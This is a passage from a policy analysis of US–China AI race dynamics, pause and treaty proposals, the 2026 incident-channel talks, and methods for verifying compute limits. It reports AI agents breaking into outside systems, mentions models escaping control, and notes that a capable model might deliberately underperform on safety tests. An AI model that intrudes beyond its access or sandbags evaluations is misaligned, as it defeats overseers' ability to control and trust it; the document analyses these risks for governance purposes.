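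Recursive self-improvement could make the lead much more valuable. Gan borrows AI Futures Project's 18-month timeline from automated coding to AI that beats the top human experts. In his version, a country at full speed makes half of that progress in the last three months. If two equal countries were three months apart, the second would be only halfway when the first finished.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even rapid self-improvement would guarantee the leader control over its rivals. A rival slightly behind could still defend itself, steal the leading model or attack the data centres that run it. Faster progress would increase the reward for cheating on an agreement, but it would also make the cheat more likely to lose control of its own AI.

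These considerations also apply to restraint by one side. Anyone who opposes holding back alone because a lost lead might be permanent has the same reason to fear cheating on a treaty. Cheating is less of a threat if leads vanish in months, but the case that a treaty is necessary is then weaker too.

### Conditional restraint

The need for an agreement does not show that governments can reach one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation essential but decline to estimate how likely it is. Gan finds that mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when a treaty would benefit both sides, so neither government can escape the race just by recognising that it would prefer the treaty. Defenders of agreements can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals while they were enemies, although arms control of that kind is rare.

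A leader also has options between an unconditional pause and a treaty. It could pause for a fixed period, offer to extend the pause if its rival joined, and resume development if the rival refused. Gan's simulation suggests that this could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe even without a treaty. The probability is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. A treaty becomes important for longer pauses, because the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%.

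These figures come from an illustrative scenario with very high risks, and they assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country gets through the transition. If the follower's own transition remains dangerous, the 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. A treaty would then have to do more than stop development for two years, perhaps by making the follower do much more safety research.

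Fudenberg and Koh describe what happens when a leader that is slightly ahead slows down first. If the follower stops racing once it draws level, both settle at a safe pace. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one example the leader then earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This 1.5% loss is small compared with the value of learning what a rival will do, though other assumptions would produce a larger one. They also show that the threat to race again after any breach can sustain restraint, provided both firms prefer lasting restraint to lasting racing.

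The threat to race if the other side cheats has to be believable. Gan finds that when the danger of a race is as high as 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out this threat. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, which makes a race more survivable. Fear of catastrophe thus gives governments a reason to sign a treaty but may make them less willing to enforce it.

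### Two countries or many

A treaty between the United States and China would leave other countries free to continue. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, and that the pressure on each to race grows as more companies join. In his calibration, three racing companies get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

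The same reasoning favours including as many countries as possible, but an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to start with. If CSIS is right that a single frontier training run will need millions of chips by 2030, few other countries could take the lead soon. A third country would also have no new American or Chinese models to copy.

A country outside a bilateral treaty could still reach the frozen frontier, because matching an old result takes less compute each year. At MIRI's median estimate, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, so matching a two-year-old model takes 1/256 of the original compute. At the older estimate of a threefold fall, it takes a ninth. A pause would probably slow the decline, since part of it comes from copying newer models, but the treaty would still protect less and less over time. The two powers would have to bring in other countries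 during the pause, perhaps by offering them trade or access to AI.

### Whether a rational government could pause

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that no self-preserving government would pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Rivals usually cooperate because they expect to keep dealing with each other, and cheating now would lose them the benefits of cooperating later. But the first country to build superintelligence might end the competition permanently, so it would no longer need its rivals' cooperation. A country could also hide its cheating, because the decisive research might look like ordinary software development or safety work until it succeeded.

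The last step uses the minimax regret rule, under which a player who cannot estimate the probabilities should choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. A government that pauses may regret it forever if a rival wins, whereas cheating risks only finite penalties, such as sanctions, so under this rule the government should cheat.

A commenter objected that AI systems might win, in which case the cheat loses too, and that a pause could reduce this risk over time. The essay's author replied that the argument takes extinction seriously, but acknowledged that it assumes the prize for winning is positive, and added that a pause would tend to attract the most reckless cheats.

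In the stag hunt above, a government that pauses while its rival races gets 0.6 less than it could have, and one that races while its rival pauses gets only 0.3 less. Racing therefore minimizes maximum regret, even though each government would rather pause if the other does. If the risk of catastrophe is above about 44% when either government races and 10% when both pause, pausing minimizes maximum regret instead. The argument against pausing alone is strong for governments that think the danger is moderate, but it doesn't show that such a pause is irrational however great the danger.

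Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) assumes continued distrust and argues that the two governments need to agree only that they want to avoid catastrophe. They would choose warning signs together in advance, such as AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is in each side's interest.

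Gan's example supports this in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust is least likely. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating if the other side would then resume racing. A side that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a cautious government would want better odds. The LessWrong essay's doubts about hidden research remain a serious problem for Wagman, because inspectors must recognise a breach soon enough to act on it to achieve even a one-in-three chance. They might notice a sudden increase in chip use, but they would need access to a company's internal work to learn how much of its research was being done by AI systems.

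## The agreements proposed and the state of US–China talks

Wagman's plan would not restrict AI development until agreed warning signs appeared. Others want a treaty that halts the most dangerous work immediately. The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed a much smaller step, telling each other when an AI system causes serious trouble.

### A halt from the start

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted one of the strictest proposed agreements. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be developed without catastrophic risks. They are concerned about human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors.

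The main limit is on the scale of training. The parties would set compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, above which the treaty restricts a training run, and would track AI chips so that nobody could assemble a large cluster unnoticed. Compute is convenient to limit because the largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than ideas or staff.

A cap on training would not by itself stop capabilities from advancing, because the same result takes less compute every year. That is a strong reason for the draft's other main limit, a ban on dangerous research, which Scher and colleagues define as research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would presumably cover work on training a large model across many small, scattered sites, even if the model itself was harmless, because inspectors would have trouble finding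 the sites.

The ban would be harder to apply than the cap. A training run uses a measurable amount of compute, whereas developing a new method may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. Regulators would have to decide which work is dangerous, a problem similar to one Redwood Research raised about "capabilities activities", and apply that decision to universities and independent researchers. Scher and colleagues would rely on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. They treat verification as a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

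The United States and China would lead the coalition, so the draft can't work without both. Its terms would be harder on China, because China is behind. American companies would keep their better models and larger stock of chips, although they could no longer use the chips to train bigger models. Whether Beijing would accept second place depends, as in Gan's example, on what it expects the race to lead to.

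A treaty like this also needs an agreed response to breaches and a policy towards countries that don't join. The parties could punish a violator by imposing sanctions, cutting off its chip supply, or resuming development themselves, though resuming development would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Because matching the frozen frontier would get cheaper, the parties would have to recruit outsiders or stop them from getting enough chips to catch up.

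Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They hope the draft will guide research and policy.

### A halt that waits for a trigger

A conditional treaty would require less of states at first, because they would commit in advance but have to stop only when AI reached a danger point. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has promoted a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty after reviewing earlier proposals. Wagman's plan has the same structure.

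Governments can sign an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence even if they disagree about how close the danger is. An official who thinks superintelligence is decades away gives up nothing by making that promise, and one who thinks it is two years away gets a commitment before it is too late.

But the parties would have to agree on who must stop when the trigger is reached. Suppose the danger point is an AI system that can do most AI research by itself, and American developers reach it seven months before Chinese developers. If each country has to stop only when its own systems get there, Chinese developers catch up and the United States loses its lead, though neither side goes past the danger point. If everyone has to stop as soon as anyone gets there, the United States keeps its lead, and China must accept that the United States has a capability China may not build.

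Either rule gives one side a reason to cheat. Under separate triggers, the leader would be tempted to hide that it had reached the danger point, perhaps by keeping its best model for internal use. Under a shared trigger, the follower might dispute that the leader had reached it, and suspect the leader of announcing it to hold back a competitor. A small gap would not remove either temptation, but both rules would be easier to accept with a gap of two months than with a gap of a year.

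If AI progress speeds up towards the end, as in Gan's timeline, governments that wait for a conditional treaty's trigger before they start training inspectors and counting chips would probably finish too late. The treaty therefore has to require its members to build the means of verification long before they need them, which makes it more expensive at the start than it looks.

### Notification and red lines

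The narrowest proposals would leave AI development unrestricted. One is an incident agreement, under which each government would tell the other about serious AI accidents, mainly so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal, so the risk is real. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought a hotline could help but found it unclear how either government would convince the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

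Such an agreement takes more preparation than setting up a telephone line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He expected one likely trigger for a report to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country.

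Kyle Chan, now a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expected the bar to be higher, set at incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

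The difference between Triolo's trigger and Chan's matters for safety. OpenAI's agents would have set off Triolo's if they had entered a Chinese company's servers, even if they damaged nothing. Under Chan's, the governments might not hear about near misses, which are worth studying to learn how AI systems escape control.

Shared red lines are promises never to do certain things with AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping adopted one in November 2024, when they agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. A red line like this can work between rivals however far apart their AI capabilities are, because each country gives up only one dangerous use of the technology.

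| Proposal | What it would bind | Who must join | What it assumes about followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Scale of training and dangerous research, from the start | The United States and China, then other countries able to catch up | They will continue unless the treaty binds them too |
| Conditional treaty | Specified development, once AI reaches a danger point | The same countries, before the danger point | They will stop at the trigger, even if the leader got there first |
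| Incident notification | Reporting of serious accidents | Governments that can make their companies report | Nothing about the size of the gap |
| Red lines on use | Particular uses, such as nuclear launch decisions | Countries that could put AI to those uses | Nothing about the size of the gap |

The agreements in the lower two rows are easier to reach because they would not slow the race, but for the same reason they would not give anyone more time for safety research.

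### What the governments agreed in September

US–China diplomacy in 2026 has stayed in those lower rows. In September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, China's state broadcaster reported (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent had said beforehand that the United States was willing to discuss avoiding common risks, and that he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models. An official quoted in 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese account of Axios' reporting, thought it made sense for the Treasury secretary to lead because he already handled much of the China relationship. As a result, the same people negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and AI.

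Xi visited Washington days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit. Each government instead published its own account of what the leaders had settled.

China's foreign ministry said the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a "China-US AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the same two outcomes but calls the dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

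The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the name does not necessarily mean that the talks concern the kind of system MIRI wants to ban. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but continued to use its own.

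The White House gave no date for opening the incident channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek article on the deal, points out that the White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

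Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gaps. One told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to move on to specifics in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the governments might first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. Neither government's September text includes consequences for failing to report.

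### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

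Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons to a much wider range of operations.

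It is doubtful how firm the promise is. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, which determines whether the rule would constrain an army much. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems.

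Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding, and that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had announced its tighter rules on chips and rented computing power.

Bessent expected the two sides to use the exchange planned for November to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. Gilad Abiri's Chinese opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed a related topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing that could lead to rules for developers. Sharing best practices would leave each government free to ignore them, but if both countries tested models in the same way, their inspectors would find it easier to agree later on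 whether a model had exceeded a limit.

It is unclear whether the November meeting happened. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says the two sides had settled on 27 November but cites no source for the date. No public account of a meeting that day, or of any result, seems to have appeared by the end of the month.

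So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to open a channel whose rules they have not published and, according to Bessent, to keep humans in military decisions. None of this limits how much compute either country may use to train a model, what research its companies may do or how fast they may develop AI.

### Beijing and the calls to slow down

China's foreign ministry answered the American companies' appeals in the same week as the September talks in New York. It rejected a slowdown, warned against spreading panic, and said all parties should work together to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial to humanity. Rejecting a slowdown does not amount to denying that AI could escape human control.

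Chinese officials and state media discuss the danger of losing control of AI fairly openly. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). 玉渊谭天 wants both governments to learn immediately when a model escapes or gets out of control, and argues that without a record of such cases nobody can work out how the risk develops. Gao Wen wants to restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals, which reflects the same concern.

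These statements fit a policy of developing quickly while watching for specific failures. They give Beijing a reason to accept notification and perhaps a list of forbidden capabilities, but not yet a cap on training. The country proposing the freeze also leads the race and is tightening its chip controls, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the freeze is meant to preserve the American lead. In its post, 玉渊谭天 demanded that China take a full part in the discussions and that more countries have a voice, which suggests some wariness of rules made in America.

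By November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, China had responded by agreeing to a channel for reporting such events, but it still opposed slowing down AI development. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might change that policy, as Leicht and Singer expect.

### How far the talks could go

American specialists expect little more. Chan thinks a "grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty for AI" is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

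McGuire said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. If he is right, the fast catch-up that makes it risky for the United States to stop alone also makes China less willing to stop with it.

Chan said Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions on AI. But that confidence gives him little reason to accept a limit on the race, and Trump had said that he would not allow regulations that control or suppress the technology.

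Both judgements describe the governments now in office and their relationship in autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to what either government would accept after a catastrophe or with clearer evidence of danger. The people 玉渊谭天 interviewed were more optimistic about cooperation than they had been a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that California could build trust and institutions first if the federal government moved slowly. California can regulate companies based there, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it cannot make a treaty for the United States.

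The incident channel is likely to be the first test of such trust. Triolo thinks it could remain useful when tensions are high if the two governments can protect sensitive information. An honest report of an escape might reveal to a rival what the escaped model could do, how its developer had tried to contain it, and which defences had failed. When an incident was more serious, the other government would want to know more about it, but the government reporting it would also want to hide more.

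## What inspectors could check

A treaty that limited AI training would require each government to learn far more about the other's work than an incident channel would. Verification means checking whether another party is keeping to agreed rules, mostly by looking for breaches. Enforcement is a separate step. Inspectors can find that a country has exceeded a limit, but governments have to decide how to respond.

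### What leaves a trace

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to help develop frontier models or the chips behind them. Outsiders can observe all of this to some degree, but they are much less likely to notice an idea, a piece of code or a small experiment, which looks like any other computing job.

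Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose accounting for compute, because electricity has too many other uses to be a reliable guide, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track. Their scheme covers any use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. It leaves out smaller jobs because inspectors would have to intrude on ordinary computers to check them, and sampling cannot reliably distinguish a small breach from random error.

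Testing the products that companies sell would not be enough, since a company can keep its best model for internal use. Inspectors would have to answer four questions about each country:

1. Did its declared computing work happen as described?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did its declared data centres also do undeclared work?
4. Does it have large numbers of chips that it has not declared?

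A country that cheats needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if the country could hide another one.

Secrecy makes inspection harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. For an AI company, those secrets are the weights and code that inspectors would most like to see. Most methods that protect them need new technology, and the methods available now require the inspected country to let inspectors in.

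### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked what governments could do about a well-funded state determined to cheat. They started with the location of AI chips, because inspectors can't check how a country uses chips they don't know about.

Governments could begin simply, by each declaring the data centres that house their country's AI chips and registering the chips. Inspectors would visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras and gate controls so that nobody could move chips between visits. New chips would be easier to track because inspectors could record them as they left the factory. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years, because the factories depend on a few specialised machines.

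The first count of chips would be the hardest part. Millions of AI chips are already in use, nobody has tracked them centrally, and the owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them. IFP points out that developers in both countries also use large amounts of compute in third countries, so hosts such as Malaysia would have to admit inspectors too.

Searching for secret data centres is a weaker method. Satellites can spot large building projects and new power lines, but they can't reliably tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and sometimes they can't tell one from another industrial building. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rather track the chips.

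Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. The chip would sign each answer with a secret digital key. If a state extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and it is unclear whether today's chips protect their keys well enough to prevent this. The method would reveal only a rough location and spare a country most inspectors' visits to its data centres, but it would take years to develop.

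### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. This is hard because the same chips train models and serve customers, and both jobs consist of basic arithmetic. Switching the chips off would rule out forbidden training, but it would also stop every service that runs on them.

The alternative is compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the work they have verified and ask whether the remaining capacity is enough for a breach. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm how it used 95% of them. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the other 360,000 chip-hours could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3.2-Exp.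 That 5% gap would matter a great deal if a treaty capped training near the level of that model, but hardly at all if it banned only runs a hundred times larger.

Inspectors would also find it hard to match the computation an operator declares with the amount its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would need to know how much repetition is normal before they could tell an honest discrepancy from a hidden job.

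Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would then rerun a few segments of their choice and check that the results matched the saved copies. This takes far less compute than the original run and can confirm almost any claim about the run, including its size and training data. But the operator would have to hand over the model, and would do so only if the inspectors used machines that both sides believed to be secure.

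Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together. It would work in four steps:

1. Hardware in the inspected country's own data centre produces a short string of characters for each job, called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the job's data, but the country cannot later pass off different data as the original.
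2. The country sends the encrypted data from the jobs under inspection to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, then run tests that the other side has kept secret.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Security features in existing chips could produce the commitments, as could new devices on the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues would consider using both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the scheme.

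Other methods reveal less about a company's work but are easier to fool. Training usually draws more power than serving customers, with sharp peaks when thousands of chips work in step, so an electricity meter roughly indicates what a data centre is doing. A state could disguise the pattern if it accepted slower training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code once, record the power pattern of an approved job, and return if the pattern changes.

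They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering text questions takes only dozens to a few hundred chips working closely together. A treaty could allow groups of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the world. Inspectors would use cameras and visits to check that nobody had changed the wiring, and no company would have to show its code. But the limits might prevent companies from serving image and video models, and they could fail if methods of training over slow connections improve.

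In the longer run, engineers could put a small trusted computer beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This computer could record or restrict what the chip does, and an international authority could update its rules remotely. Each side would have to be convinced that the other had not built a back door into the computer.

### Checking safety tests

An agreement might also require companies to test models before release, a practice that Bessent hoped to discuss with China in November. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it uses, and that neither side had stolen the other's secrets in the process.

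Some AI chips can already help inspectors, because they can run code in a protected area that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Both sides would approve the code in advance. During the test, the chip would produce a digital fingerprint of the model, and inspectors would compare it with that of the model in use. The company would keep its weights secret, and the testers would keep their questions secret so that the company could not train for them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic. But Nvidia did not design its version of this protected area to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state that owned the chips could attempt.

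Even a secure test can give the wrong result. Developers who now tune their models to score well would want low scores under a treaty that limited dangerous abilities. A capable model might also underperform deliberately. Testers can miss abilities that someone later finds a way to draw out. Better hardware would not solve these problems, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that tests have revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

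### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification, each designed to answer all four questions about a country. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

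Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the fullest view, but the United States would have to trust chips from Huawei, and China would have to trust chips from Nvidia. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip do not need the latest manufacturing technology, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory.

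Researchers disagree about how far a treaty could rely on people to reveal breaches. A secret project needs staff, and some of them may talk. Scher and Thiergart would offer asylum to whistleblowers and let international inspectors interview staff in neutral places. They think these methods would be critical if governments needed a verification system soon. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to be a treaty's main method of verification. Baker and colleagues think whether a breach is revealed depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are, which probably favours a state that can frighten its employees.

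Using several methods together improves the odds of catching a breach if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of catching a breach in time, the chance that at least one does is about 66%, roughly twice what was needed to deter cheating in Gan's prisoner's dilemma. The chance would be lower if the methods shared a weakness. For example, a government that silenced its researchers would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

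### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei's September plan starts with such evaluators. They could learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as which models the company keeps for internal use, how much of its research is done by AI systems, and whether staff follow the safety rules.

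Evaluators would see only the company that admitted them, so they couldn't rule out a second project elsewhere. They would therefore complement a register of chips but could not replace it. Scher and Thiergart also warn that inspectors who read a company's code may struggle to be sure it is the code the company runs.

A company can bind evaluators from its own country with contracts and domestic law, but foreign evaluators would be much harder to accept. Followers catch up partly by learning the leader's methods, so a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic could shorten the American lead just by doing the job well. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with home, or who come from a neutral party. Each country could instead rely on its own evaluators and share their findings, but each government would then have to trust the other's evaluators to report honestly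 on their own country's companies.

IFP describes a possible substitute, an AI system that both sides trust. It would read a company's sensitive files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The company might be able to manipulate the system, and IFP expects a constant contest between people trying to fool it and people trying to fix it.

Neither human nor AI inspectors could check every rule. For example, IFP thinks it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify a rule that companies may use reinforcement learning only to make models safer. An evaluator who attended a project's meetings might form an opinion about the project's purpose, but would have trouble proving it to a foreign government.

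### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. Baker and colleagues adapted their four questions from one of its frameworks. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors check that the declarations are accurate and complete. Intelligence agencies help look for omissions. A refusal to cooperate counts as evidence of a breach, and the agency leaves punishment to governments, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. An AI treaty could copy all of this. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines how each of the agency's tools might apply to AI.

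The Cold War also shows that rivals will accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and the START treaty on long-range weapons let each side continuously monitor what passed through the gates of certain sites. Counting AI chips and monitoring the gates of data centres would be much the same work.

Inspectors would learn less from counting AI chips than from counting missiles. A missile treaty limits the missiles themselves, so inspectors learn most of what they need to know by finding one. But a company can use the same AI chip to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Uranium is a closer parallel because it also has permitted and forbidden uses. However, its radioactivity helps inspectors detect it, while a missing AI chip looks from a distance like any other computer part.

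Inspecting AI also puts more at risk than counting missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods, while governments only began to pay close attention to large-scale AI in 2023.

AI has one advantage for inspectors, because cryptography lets one computer prove something about its data to another without revealing the data. Inspectors could in principle check a computation while learning almost nothing else about it. Harack and colleagues argue, against the common view, that digital activity need not be harder to verify than physical objects, and point out that the internet already depends on digital verification on a global scale. But nobody has yet tried cryptographic inspection against a state that controls the buildings, the chips and the staff.

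### How long preparation would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long governments would need to make each method usable. The last column describes what the inspected country or company would have to accept.

| Method | What it would confirm | Time needed | Cost in secrecy or intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspections | Where chips are | Under 1 year | Visits to data centres |
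| Chips that report their location | Where chips are | 2 to 4 years | Rough location only |
| Limits on connections between chips | No large training run | Under 1 year | Visits, cameras and some lost services |
| Power patterns checked against an approved job | No change in how chips are used | Under 2 years | Occasional access to code |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Declared run was genuine | 1 to 5 years | Model and data enter a shared data centre |
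| Trusted computer beside each chip | Chips obey the rules | 2 to 5 years | A device that can monitor or restrict the chip |
| Tests in a chip's protected area | Right model took the test | 1 to 4 years | Little, if the chip is secure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any claim | Under 1 year | Foreign contact with staff |

They thought that a national government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many methods in months and robust ones in a few years. Harack and colleagues similarly judged that governments could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres in 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. New devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to develop, while new features inside them would take years to design and spread through the world's stock of chips.

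These estimates assume an effort that had barely begun by the summer of 2026. IFP found that none of the technologies was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. It wants the US government and industry to build test clusters and a pilot data centre, and to hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements undetected. A good set of test hardware might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for an AI company. One precedent is Project Vela, which the US military's research agency ran to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

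The American lead is much shorter than the few years it would take to develop robust verification, so the United States could not build the inspection system during a unilateral pause. It would have to start while still racing, ideally with China doing the same, since each side would need to trust the other's equipment.

If governments signed an agreement before the technology to verify it was ready, they would have to rely on intelligence agencies, limits on how chips connect and large numbers of inspectors, or shut data centres down. Those methods suit a blunt rule, such as a ban on all large training runs, far better than a rule about how fast companies may improve their models. IFP warns that "pacing" could therefore turn into a euphemism for pausing.

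## Whether the spread of know-how defeats verification

Most of these inspection methods involve counting chips and checking how large groups of them are used. They would become less useful if a cheat needed fewer chips every year. The number of chips needed to repeat a result has been falling this way, which is one reason followers stay so close to the frontier.

### The objection

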